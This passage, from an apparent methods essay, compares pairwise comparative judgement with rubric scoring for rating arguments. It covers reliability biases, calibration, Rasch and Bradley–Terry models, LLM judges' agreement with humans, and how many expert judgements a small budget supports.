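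With random pairs, about 25 comparisons in each later round would be between a first-round winner and a first-round loser, and each side would win about half of them. After ten rounds, the first-round winners would have won about 59 per cent of all comparisons between the two groups, and the estimated gap would have fallen to about 0.4 and would still be falling.

Real software mixes the groups more than this, but a weaker version of the problem remains. An essay that wins early by luck is then paired with others that the model also scores highly. If it wins half of those comparisons, the model scores it about the same as them, even though they may all have been lucky.

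Stretching the scale can raise SSR because the formula subtracts the average squared error from the variance of the final scores, then divides the result by that variance. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.6, reliability is 3.4/4, or 0.85. If adaptive pairing stretches the scale by half, the variance rises to 9. With the same calculated error, reliability rises to 8.4/9, or 0.93, although the judges have provided no new information.

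Adaptive pairing should also make judges agree less often, since they see more pairs that are hard to tell apart. It can therefore raise the reliability figure while lowering the percentage agreement.

The bias can lead researchers to stop collecting comparisons too early, because they use reliability to decide when they have enough. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* warns that the bias can also change the order of the items, and that the usual statistical corrections don't remove it. The law exam study also used adaptive software, so its reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 may be too high.

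Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing pairs at random, or by any other rule that ignores earlier verdicts. They can also check for it by having two separate groups of judges each build a scale, then correlating the two scales. The two International Baccalaureate teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64, despite a reliability of 0.95.

### Turning scores into pairs

The fairest way to compare agreement in the two formats is to convert rubric scores into pairwise verdicts. If a rater gives one argument 0.7 and another 0.4, the scores imply that the first is better. Researchers can then compare how often two raters' implied verdicts match with how often raters agree when they choose directly.

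*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* collected both scores and pairwise comparisons from eight people. Each person scored how well ten captions fitted their images, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each also made ten comparisons between captions for different images and ten between captions for the same image.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Kappa | Average quality gap in a pair |
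|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts implied by scores | 85% | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Comparisons, different images | 95% | 0.85 | 2.57 |
| Comparisons, same image | 90% | 0.78 | 1.16 |

The quality gaps come from the average scores other people had given the captions. The gap for implied verdicts is calculated from those scores across all 45 possible pairs. Raters agreed most about captions for different images, but those pairs were also the easiest. The same-image comparisons are a better match for the scores. Their gaps were slightly smaller than those between the scored captions, yet raters still agreed more when comparing than when scoring, which is modest evidence that comparing helped.

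This evidence is only modest because the samples are tiny. Each comparison task had 80 individual choices. Two went against the majority when the captions were for different images, and four did when they were for the same image, so the difference between 95 and 90 per cent reflects only two choices. Judging two captions for one image may also be easier because the rater has only one picture to look at, which is unrelated to the format.

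When the study converts scores into pairwise preferences, it leaves out any pair of captions that a rater scored equally. One rater gave seven captions a 1 and three captions a 5, so 24 of that person's 45 pairs were dropped. In the comparison tasks, raters had to choose one caption over the other. Raters probably give equal scores most often to captions that are hard to separate, so leaving out ties makes their scores look more consistent.

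Direct comparisons raise the same problem when raters can call a tie. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI assistants that ask users questions before answering, people made 96 comparisons between pairs of answers and called 39 of them ties. They agreed with an LLM judge on 41 of the other 57, or 72 per cent. If each tie counts as half an agreement, the figure falls to 63 per cent. Researchers who compare formats should apply the same rule for ties to both and report the number of ties.

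In a comparison task, where the verdicts are usually "left" and "right", kappa depends on how often raters use each. One person in the caption study agreed with each of the others on eight of the ten different-image pairs, for a kappa of 0.41. If the researchers had swapped left and right in two of the pairs on which everyone chose the left-hand side, kappa would have been 0.60, with no change in anyone's opinion. Researchers can avoid this by putting the better item on each side equally often, or by taking chance agreement to be 50 per cent. On the 50 per cent assumption, the 55 per cent agreement among lawyers is a kappa of about 0.1.

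Researchers can convert scores into pairwise orderings without collecting new data if two or more people have already scored several arguments on the same question. This would have shown that Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed more about order than about exact scores. But it can't show whether those raters would have agreed even more by comparing directly, because some of them would need to make the comparisons.

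### Language models that compare arguments

An agreement figure for an LLM judge can be equally hard to interpret. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models repeat the comparisons in Gienapp and colleagues' collection of debate-portal arguments. The models judged 13,952 pairs on logic, rhetoric and dialectical quality, and could answer "A", "B" or "tie". These models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were older and much weaker than current ones.

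| Judge | Same verdict as the human | Reported kappa | Rank correlation with human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, shown three examples | 53% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Always answers "A" | 47% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-22B, no examples | 43% | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Random guessing | 36% | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, told to reason first | 22% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The kappa values that Ocampo and colleagues report are not on the usual scale, including the best model's 0.49, which they describe as moderate agreement. Ordinary kappa is about 0 for random guessing and exactly 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer, but they report 0.29 and 0.43 for these, respectively. For logic, the best model matched the human verdict on 53 per cent of pairs. The shares of "A", "B" and "tie" in the model's and the humans' verdicts imply chance agreement of 42 per cent, so kappa by the standard formula is about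 0.19.

A model's agreement with humans on pairs is also a poor guide to the quality of its ranking, as the two Mistral models show. Mistral-22B chose the argument shown second about 90 per cent of the time. This matched the human verdict fairly often, because the second argument won about 41 per cent of the human comparisons, but the resulting ranking was useless. Mistral-7B rated most pairs as ties, so it rarely matched the human verdict. The preferences it did give carried some information, though, and its ranking was better.

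Only one crowd worker judged each pair on each dimension, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed and how much better any model could have done. Even a model that judged perfectly would have disagreed with the careless workers. Studies that test LLM judges should have at least two people judge some of the same pairs, to show what level of agreement is realistic.

The models' verdicts agreed more with each other than with people's. The reported kappa was 0.74 between Qwen2.5-72B and the best model, and 0.49 between the best model and humans, both on the same unusual scale. This agreement alone can't show whether the models' verdicts reflected the same real qualities, partly obscured by noise in the human verdicts, or the same biases.

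### When raters share a bias

The same doubt applies to people. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: the argument's quality, a bias that all the raters share, and noise that differs between raters. If these have variances Q, B and N, then for the average of k raters

reliability = (Q + B) / (Q + B + N/k)

share due to quality = Q / (Q + B + N/k)

Suppose quality (Q) contributes 0.5 to the variance in scores, a bias that raters share (B) contributes 0.3, and each rater's independent noise (N) contributes 2. With 5 raters, the reliability of the average score is 0.67, and 42 per cent of its variance is due to quality. With 20 raters, reliability rises to 0.89, but the share due to quality rises only to 56 per cent. Adding more raters brings reliability close to 1, but the share due to quality stays below 63 per cent, because the reliability formula counts shared bias as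 part of quality.

The law exams suggest how this can happen. Climate law had the higher reliability of the two courses, even though four of its five examiners had a median time of about 90 seconds or less per comparison, and two of them took only 18 to 24 seconds. The answers were 1,000 to 3,000 words long. Each paper came up about three times per examiner, so the examiners may have remembered papers from earlier comparisons, but some admitted that they hadn't read everything.

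An independent expert and the course coordinator regraded the six papers that had moved by two grades or more. One tax law paper had received an A from the comparisons and a C from the original examiner. The reviewers gave it a strong D and a weak C, and said its structure was very clear but its reasoning was superficial. The expert also looked at papers that had moved by one grade. Of the 25 that had gone down, 17 were hard to read and none was notably fluent. Of the 26 that had gone up, 13 were fluent and only 4 were hard to read.

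Egelandsdal and Færstad think the examiners may have agreed partly because they all responded to clarity and structure. This seems plausible, but the expert apparently knew which papers had gone up, and that could have influenced what the expert noticed. Tax law examiners had to give a short reason for each verdict, and most spent much longer on each pair. Their grades matched the original grades no better, but their papers were also longer, so this is weak evidence about whether giving reasons helps.

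Essay length is a more measurable candidate for a shared bias in the ratings of the Flemish essays. It explained 28.9 per cent of the variation in the pairwise scores, 8.7 per cent for general impressions and 2.6 per cent for the rubric. Part of that difference arises because noisy scores correlate less with everything, including length. Correcting for this by dividing each figure by the reliability of its scores gives about 35, 18 and 3 per cent, so the pairwise scores still depended most on length. Some of this dependence may be justified, because a longer essay has room for more arguments and rebuttals.

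Adding more raters of the same kind can't reveal a shared bias. Researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the verdicts change, as in the experiment that reversed the lengths of the legal texts. To test whether layout influences raters, they could have an editor fix only the layout of a few well-reasoned but poorly laid out critiques, then give the original and edited versions to different raters. If the edited versions win many more comparisons against the same set of other critiques, the raters have been agreeing partly about layout.

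## Calibration and designs that combine the formats

A panel comparing three bad critiques of utilitarianism will still rank one of them first, so researchers need calibrated scores to know how good that critique is. Calibration can fail if raters use the scale differently, if their standards drift between batches, or if an LLM judge's scores don't match people's.

### What comparison removes and what it hides

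Even trained raters use the same scale differently. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators trained in the same error-marking scheme judged similar batches of machine translations. Their average scores varied by up to 20 per cent either side of the mean for English to German, and up to 30 per cent for Chinese to English. Pairwise comparison removes this problem because a rater's severity applies to both items and cancels out.

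Drift is harder to deal with. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a rater's severity can change over time and needs monitoring. Suppose a rater scores 50 critiques in March and 50 in June, and the June scores are 0.1 lower on average. The June critiques may be worse, or the rater may have become stricter. Comparing pairs within each month instead would remove the effect of any change in strictness, but it would also hide any change in average quality, because each month's Bradley–Terry scale has its own arbitrary zero.

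An LLM judge can rank arguments well and still score them all far too high, and checking only its pairwise verdicts won't reveal the error. The size of the error can also depend on the instructions. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved the average scores of four language models by 22 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. A correction that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

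### Training and standardising raters

The simplest fix is to train raters on shared examples. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters first scored the same five recorded conversations alone. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements criterion by criterion, and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. After that, they scored the main set of 209, each in a different random order so that tiredness wouldn't affect the same items for everyone.

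Scoring five examples together can reveal ambiguities in a rubric, but five are too few to establish that raters now share a scale. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two experts scored five interpreters' performances as a check before the main study. Their intraclass correlation for language quality was 0.93, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.27 to 0.99.

Researchers can also standardise each rater's scores afterwards, using that rater's own average and spread, as *ELQA* (2022) did with ratings of answers to questions about English. This puts raters on a common scale, but a standardised score shows only how an answer compares with the others that the rater saw. If a rater gives three critiques 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the standardised scores are −1, 0 and 1, and they would be the same for 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. As with pairwise comparison, the results don't show whether the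 best critique in a batch is good or poor.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity from the arguments that raters have in common, so it doesn't have to assume that every rater got an equally good batch. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this version to human and LLM ratings of summaries:

ln [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

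P(c) is the probability that a rater gives the score c. θ is the quality of the text and ρ is the rater's severity. δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to get from a score of c to c + 1.

If a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, all equally hard to meet, the researcher can set δ and τ to zero, and the log of the odds of a "yes" is then θ − ρ.

Two raters first apply the rubric to the same 20 arguments, making 200 decisions each, and disagree on 50. The lenient rater said yes and the strict rater said no in 44 of these, and the reverse happened in the other 6. Under the model, the ratio between these counts depends only on the difference in severity. Quality cancels out because both raters judged the same arguments, just as severity cancels out in a pairwise comparison. That difference is ln(44/6), or about 2. If the average severity is zero, the lenient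 rater's severity is about −1 and the strict rater's is about +1.

The strict rater then scores argument A alone and says yes to 5 criteria. The lenient rater scores argument B alone and says yes to 7:

θ_A = ln(5/5) + 1 = 1.00

θ_B = ln(7/3) − 1 = −0.15

A ranks above B, although B has more points. Under the model, the lenient rater would have given A about 9 points. But the gap of 1.15 has a standard error of about 1.0, so ten decisions per argument are too few to be confident about the order. A halo effect would make the estimate even less certain, because the ten decisions would no longer be independent.

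The correction depends on the 20 shared arguments. If the raters had no arguments in common, the model couldn't separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the arguments that rater scored.

Researchers can enter an LLM judge as one more rater, and the Rasch model will correct for its general leniency. It won't correct for a bias towards confident prose, because that affects some arguments and not others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the model assume that a rater is equally severe towards every text and that the order of rating makes no difference. Drift in a rater's severity over time violates the second assumption. Newer versions relax some of these assumptions but have more parameters to estimate.

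*Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor model fit as information about the items, the raters or the quality being measured, rather than as a fault in the model to adjust away. In *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, three raters scored each of 500 argumentative essays after two hours' retraining, and the researchers dropped 67 essays, mostly or wholly because their scores fitted the model poorly. Dropping poorly fitting philosophical critiques could remove the ones on which raters have different ideas of a good argument, so researchers should reread those critiques first.

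### Why squared error rewards cautious scores

Researchers often test an LLM judge by its average squared error against human scores. Suppose the human scores are all 0 or 1, and a judge picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, the average is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

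The judge's result has improved even though its ability to assess the arguments has not. Cooper and colleagues warn about this effect, which can even rank a worse judge above a better one. For example, a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time and answers 0.4 or 0.6 has an error of 0.24, while one that is right 75 per cent of the time and answers 0 or 1 has an error of 0.25.

Caution is useful if the score is meant to forecast what an expert would say, but it makes it harder to tell which judge understands arguments better. Luck in guessing the average has the same effect. If the human scores average 0.3, a judge that gives everything 0.6 has a squared error 0.09 higher than one that gives everything 0.3, though neither has understood anything. Researchers can reduce both effects by fitting a curve from each judge's scores to the human scores on half of the validation set, then measuring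 the error of the recalibrated scores on the other half.

Ranking measures avoid the problem because scores of 0.2 and 0.8 put two critiques in the same order as scores of 0 and 1. These measures are the better choice when the judge has to pick the best of several critiques.

Ranking measures discard the level of the scores and, in the simplest versions, the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a position has one good critique and nine bad ones. Of the 45 pairs, 36 contain two bad critiques, so a plain count of wrongly ordered pairs would mostly reflect noise. Weighting each mistake by the gap between the human scores, as Cooper and colleagues do, largely fixes this. But no ranking measure can show whether a judge can recognise a strong critique without comparing it to others.

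### Comparisons for the order, scores for the level

If comparisons give a better order and only scores give a level of quality, researchers could collect both and combine them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tried this with 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flower-and-bird, landscape and figure paintings. Five specialists in each type judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

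The specialists first scored every painting of their type from 1 to 5 and could consult reference paintings for each level at any time. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. So the same people judged the same paintings on the same criteria in both formats.

The reference paintings didn't produce a common scale. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s from 10 to 81 per cent. Specialists in different types saw different paintings, which may explain some of the variation, but each type had a similar mix of good, medium and poor work.

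| | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the specialists' rankings (1 = identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Pairs on which all five gave the same verdict | 42% | 29% |
| Kappa for verdicts on pairs | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Total time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

For the verdicts on pairs, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into wins, losses and ties.

The comparisons produced more agreement than the scores but took 15 times as long. On each criterion, a specialist scored each painting once but compared it with others about 24 times, so the comparisons should have produced steadier rankings even if each judgement was no more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tried to equalise the counts by turning scores into pairs, but these pairs involve no extra human effort.

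The comparisons also look less impressive per hour. One specialist's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, and took about 7.2 hours. Three specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the whole panel's scores, and took about 1.4 hours between them. (Three members of a panel of five will naturally match it better than one, so this flatters the scores.)

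The figures for pairs are fairer, but other features of the design may have helped the comparisons. The specialists always made them after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings. A five-point scale also produces many ties. Every specialist preferred the first painting in more than half of the pairs (53 to 70 per cent). Either the better painting tended to come first, or the specialists all tended to favour whichever painting came first, which would raise agreement without improving their judgements.

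The method of combining the two formats has three steps:

1. For each type of painting and each criterion, choose three to six anchors. These are paintings that the specialists scored around 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement.
2. Estimate every painting's quality from the comparisons, using the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. After each pass through the comparisons, move each anchor's rating 15 per cent of the way towards the value its score implies.
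3. Convert each rating, q, to the five-point scale with the formula score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)), choosing a and b to fit all the anchors together.

The formula gives 3 when aq + b is 0 and 4 when aq + b is 1.1. A painting that usually beats anchors scored 3 and loses to anchors scored 4 therefore gets a score between 3 and 4, whatever its own average score was.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 when neither used anchors. Their rankings had a correlation above 0.99 in both cases. This supports the view that anchors affect the level of the scores but hardly affect their order. The closer agreement between scores doesn't show that the level is right, because both calculations used the same anchors and the study had no independent measure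 of quality.

In the same project, a small vision-language model initially gave the paintings an average score of 4.48, while the combined expert scores averaged 2.95. Training the model only on its own majority verdicts about pairs raised its rank correlation with the experts from 0.50 to 0.63, but its average score was still 4.27.

Another version turned the model's comparisons into scores spread across the whole scale and trained on those. It reached a correlation of 0.71 and an average of 2.84. But this method always gives the best training painting about 4.8 and the worst about 1.2, however good or bad they are. It probably worked because the test paintings were a balanced mix.

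### Anchor items and graded exemplars

Researchers can use anchor items without elaborate statistics. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares translation quality across languages, using different raters for each. Every rater also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, chosen because earlier raters had agreed about them. If the agreed average on these pairs is 3.0 and a rater's average is 3.2, the researcher subtracts 0.2 from all of that rater's scores.

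In their main study, they applied this correction to each language as a whole. The correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 0.80 to 0.85. A more complex correction that also stretched the scale did slightly worse, at 0.84.

This took 1,000 extra judgements per rater, but a panel that rates arguments could manage with far fewer. If a rater's score for one anchor typically differs from the agreed score by 0.20, after allowing for the rater's severity, 16 anchors would measure that severity with a standard error of 0.05. At 5 to 15 minutes per anchor, as short critiques took for Cooper and colleagues, this would take each rater between 80 minutes and four hours.

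Anchors can also show whether the June critiques were worse or the rater had become stricter. If the rater's scores for comparable anchors fell by 0.1 as well, the rater became stricter. In pairwise comparisons, anchors can show whether the winner is good in absolute terms. If all three dreadful critiques of utilitarianism nearly always lose to a critique that experts consider barely publishable, even the best of the three isn't good enough to publish.

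One design uses pairwise comparisons to place sample texts on a scale, then has raters score new texts against graded exemplars chosen from it. Humphry and Heldsinger (2020), in *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, had 23 teachers make 3,532 comparisons of 160 stories by children aged 5 to 12. They chose 17 stories evenly spaced along the resulting scale and described the typical features of writing at each level. Other teachers then scored stories by deciding which exemplar each one most resembled, or which two it fell between.

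Scoring took about 7.4 minutes per story once teachers knew the exemplars. The average correlation between two teachers' scores was 0.84 in one group and 0.86 in another. The wide age range must have helped, since a five-year-old's story is easy to tell from a twelve-year-old's. Even with the exemplars, teachers still differed in severity, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 64 for the differences between stories. The harshest teachers scored about 30 points below the rest. Humphry and Heldsinger declare a commercial interest in software for the method.

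Building the scale from 3,532 comparisons would take 59 hours even at one minute each, which makes sense only if raters will score a lot of new texts. A small panel could instead take its exemplars from the critiques that Cooper and colleagues' raters discussed at length. However, raters may find it hard to match a critique of utilitarianism to an exemplar about approval voting.

### Comparisons that record more than a winner

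Raters can also say how much better the winner is. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. The table gives their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) and how often two translations tied, with Chinese-to-English results first and English-to-German results second.

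| Task | Agreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.22, 0.23 | 7%, 7% |
| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.25, 0.36 | 17%, 12% |
| Say which is better or much better, or that they are about the same | 0.24, 0.24 | 19%, 16% |

Choosing with a margin cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, and the translators agreed at least as well. In principle, a margin also preserves more information than a bare verdict. When two texts are equally good, a verdict with five well-spaced options can keep 92 per cent of the information in the difference a rater senses, compared with 64 per cent for a yes-or-no verdict. But raters may mean different things by "much better", so differences in how they use a scale are still a problem, though a milder one. A margin also doesn't show how good either argument is, because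 one terrible argument can be much better than another.

Written criteria can also guide a comparison. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* describes Cambridge studies in which examiners used the exam's assessment objectives to guide their choice of the better essay overall. This adds little more than the time to read the objectives, but each comparison still records only which essay the examiner chose.

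Marking errors side by side is slower, but gives each text its own score as well as an order. When the same error appeared in both translations, the translators marked it consistently 68 per cent of the time for Chinese to English, up from 27 per cent when they saw the translations separately. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 per cent. Practice may explain part of the increase, because Song and colleagues had collected the separate marks a year earlier. The side-by-side format didn't seem to distort the scores. One system scored −0.29 and −0.31 (lower is better) when the translators judged it beside two other systems in turn.

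A philosopher could likewise read two critiques of the same position, score both with a rubric and then say which is better. Scoring would take 10 to 30 minutes, at 5 to 15 minutes per critique, and choosing would add very little time because the philosopher has just read both. If the preferred critique has the lower score, the philosopher should look at both again before moving on.

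## How many items a small budget supports

An expert who judges arguments for 20 hours, at ten minutes a judgement, makes 120 judgements. The best way to allocate them depends on the study's aim. To check an LLM judge, a researcher can collect one verdict on each of 120 separate pairs and count how often the LLM agrees with the expert. To place arguments on a scale, the researcher needs several judgements of each one, so the same hours cover 60 arguments scored twice or, because each comparison covers two arguments, 20 arguments compared 12 times each. To tell two AI systems apart, the researcher needs only the average difference between them and can make few judgements of each argument.

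Ten minutes is a middling figure. The lawyers took about two minutes per comparison, while GDPval's experts took more than an hour.

| Minutes per judgement | Judgements in 20 hours | Arguments scored twice | Arguments compared 12 times each | Margin of error for 70% agreement on separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 4 points |
| 5 | 240 | 120 | 40 | 6 points |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 8 points |
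| 20 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 12 points |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 14 points |

Each row assumes that scoring and comparing take the same amount of time. If every argument is new to the expert, they may be able to compare only about 60 separate pairs in 20 hours.

### The margin of error for an LLM judge

If an LLM judge agrees with the expert on a share p of n separate pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is

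1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For 70 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 13 points at 50 pairs, 9 at 100 and 6 at 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. With 120 pairs, the true figure could be from 62 to 78 per cent. That whole range is better than guessing, but it is too wide to show whether the judge is mediocre or good.

High overall agreement can also hide failures on the items that matter most. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three LLMs choose the more natural sentence in each of 348 English pairs. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But in 19 pairs, at most half of the human judges chose the sentence that the test's designers intended. The LLMs caught only 9 to 20 per cent of these bad labels, while a single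 person caught 47 per cent.

These were grammar questions, but a validation set of arguments can have the same weakness. If 5 per cent of critiques are confident and wrong, a random sample of 120 contains about six. A researcher worried about such critiques should deliberately collect more, perhaps 40, and report the judge's results on them separately.

### Pairs that share an argument or a topic

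The margin of 8 points assumes 120 unrelated pairs, which require 240 arguments. Researchers usually have fewer arguments and reuse them across pairs. If the judge badly overrates one critique, it may get every pair with that critique wrong, so the same error is counted several times.

Suppose each pair is related to d others, and the judge's results on related pairs have a correlation of r. The pairs are then worth only

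n / (1 + dr)

separate ones. With several kinds of relation, the researcher adds a dr term for each. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between pairs that share a critique and 0.05 between pairs that share only the position under attack. Both figures are guesses, and a pilot could replace them.

| Source of the 120 pairs | Critiques needed | Worth this many separate pairs | Margin for 70% agreement |
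|---|---|---|---|
| 120 positions, 2 critiques each | 240 | 120 | 8 points |
| 40 positions, 3 critiques each | 120 | 86 | 10 points |
| 12 positions, 5 critiques each | 60 | 51 | 13 points |
| 1 position, 16 critiques | 16 | 11 | 27 points |

The last row shows why 120 verdicts about a single position are weak evidence of how the judge would do on others. The small number of positions probably also contributed to the wide intervals from Cooper and colleagues' 52 test critiques.

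Reusing critiques saves reading time. Three critiques per position looks like a good compromise, because it halves the number of critiques and widens the margin by less than two points.

### When the expert is often wrong

So far the expert's verdict has counted as correct. Suppose instead that it is right with probability h, that the LLM judge is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

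agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If experts are right 67 per cent of the time, as the lawyers were on the original texts, a perfect judge agrees with them on only 67 per cent of pairs. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with them on 60.2 per cent, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time on 56.8 per cent. The formula multiplies every gap in accuracy by 2h − 1, where h is the experts' accuracy. Here that is 0.34, so a 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 3.4-point gap in agreement.

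Small gaps need many more pairs. When two judges rule on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap. If they differ on a share D of pairs and the gap in agreement is g, then a study that will detect the gap four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, needs about

n = 7.84 × (D − g²)/g²

pairs. With D at 30 per cent, a 10-point gap takes 227 pairs if the expert is always right. The 3.4-point gap takes about 2,030, nearly nine times as many. The budget of 120 can't reliably detect even the first, since the smallest gap it would usually reveal is about 14 points.

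Having three experts judge each pair and taking the majority verdict reduces errors, but it requires more judgements in total than using single verdicts. If each expert is independently right 67 per cent of the time, the majority is right 74.5 per cent of the time, and the gap grows from 3.4 to 4.9 points. The study then needs only about 970 pairs, but three verdicts on each make 2,910 judgements, 43 per cent more than with single verdicts. The difference is larger when experts are more accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, single verdicts require about 360 judgements and majorities of three require 770.

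Three verdicts per pair can still be better when arguments are scarce or slow to prepare. In the 67 per cent example, the total time is the same either way if each pair takes about 8 minutes to prepare and each verdict takes 10. If an editor has to spend an hour cutting each critique to a standard length, majorities of three take less time. They are also better when the verdict on each item matters, as with anchor items.

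Some pairs still need a second expert, because 60 per cent agreement is a good result for the judge if experts are right 67 per cent of the time but a poor one if they are right 95 per cent of the time. If two experts agree on a share A of pairs and are equally accurate, then

h = ½ + ½√(2A − 1)

The budget could cover 90 pairs, 30 of them judged by two experts. This widens the margin for 70 per cent agreement from 8.2 to 9.5 points. If the experts agree on 56 per cent of the 30 pairs, the margin on that figure is 18 points, so h could be anywhere from 50 to 84 per cent. That range is too wide for correcting the judge's results, but such low agreement does show that the labels are noisy. Comparing the two experts' labels also won't reveal a bias they share, which would make h look too high.

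### Placing arguments on a scale

A researcher who wants a value for each argument can't rely on single judgements. The lawyers' rubric scores had a reliability of about 0.44, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of three such scores has a reliability of

3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) = 0.70

The next table applies the formula to 120 scores. The last column is based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.25 for single scores on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a variance of 0.0625, of which 56 per cent, or 0.035, is noise.

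| Scores per argument | Arguments | Reliability | Margin of error for one argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.44 | ±0.37 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.61 | ±0.26 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.70 | ±0.21 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.83 | ±0.15 |

Two scores per argument are enough to separate good critiques from bad ones, but not to distinguish a 0.5 from a 0.6, since even six scores leave a margin of error of 0.15.

Published advice on how many comparisons each item needs is easy to misread by a factor of two. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) distinguishes the number of comparisons in which each item appears from the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items. The first is twice the second because each comparison involves two items. The paper restates earlier recommendations as appearances per item, including those of Wheadon and of Bisson and colleagues, who had both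 given totals.

| Recommendation | How the source counts | Appearances per item | Arguments that 120 comparisons cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheadon | 5 times the number of items, in total | 10 | 24 |
| Verhavert and colleagues, for a reliability of 0.70 | Per item | 10–14 | 17–24 |
| Bisson and colleagues | 10 times the number of items, in total | 20 | 12 |
| Verhavert and colleagues, for a reliability of 0.90 | Per item | 26–37 | 6–9 |
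| Crompvoets and colleagues | Per item | 41 | 5 |

Kinnear and colleagues analyzed 101 data sets and concluded that "ten comparisons for every representation" (their word for an item) are generally enough. The phrase matches their wording for the total number of comparisons, so they seem to mean ten times as many comparisons as items. Each item would then appear about 20 times, because each comparison involves two items. This reading also fits their advice to aim for a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

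Calculations with the Bradley–Terry model support the same conclusion. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets et al., 2022) took the spread of quality for its simulations from 135 student texts arguing about whether to have children, whose Bradley–Terry values had a variance of 1.59. With that variance and random pairs, 10 appearances per item give a reliability of roughly 0.72, 12 give 0.76 and 20 give 0.84. If the arguments are much closer in quality, with a variance of 0.5, 12 appearances give only about 0.55.

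The recommendation of 41 comes from *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, which found that many necessary for the reliability figure itself to be accurate. The scores can be useful with far fewer.

Including each of 20 arguments in twelve comparisons is defensible if the arguments vary widely. The standard error of each argument's value is then about 0.7, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.4 either side. Two arguments on which raters split four to one are also about 1.4 apart. The scale can therefore show which arguments are near the top, but it can't reliably order arguments with similar values.

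By the break-even formula, 12 comparisons per argument are about as reliable as four scores if comparing adds no accuracy. Four scores with a reliability of 0.44 each would give a combined reliability of 0.76, the same as the 12 comparisons, but would take 80 judgements instead of 120. Comparing makes sense here only if it is more accurate or much faster.

Gienapp and colleagues' sampling method could spread the comparisons evenly over the 20 arguments. If the researcher checks reliability by correlating the scales from two groups of experts, each group has only six comparisons per argument, so the correlation will underestimate the reliability of the full scale. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for this. A correlation of 0.60 between the groups implies a reliability of about 0.75 for the full scale.

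### Telling two systems apart

Suppose two AI systems each write a critique of the same 120 positions, and an expert picks the better critique of each. If the systems are equally good, chance alone will usually keep each one's win rate between 41 and 59 per cent. The number of pairs needed to detect a true win rate of p, again four times out of five, is

n = { [0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))] / (p − 0.5) }²

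The study needs 47 pairs to detect a win rate of 70 per cent, 194 to detect 60 per cent, and 782 to detect 55 per cent. With 120 pairs, it can usually detect a win rate of 63 per cent or more.

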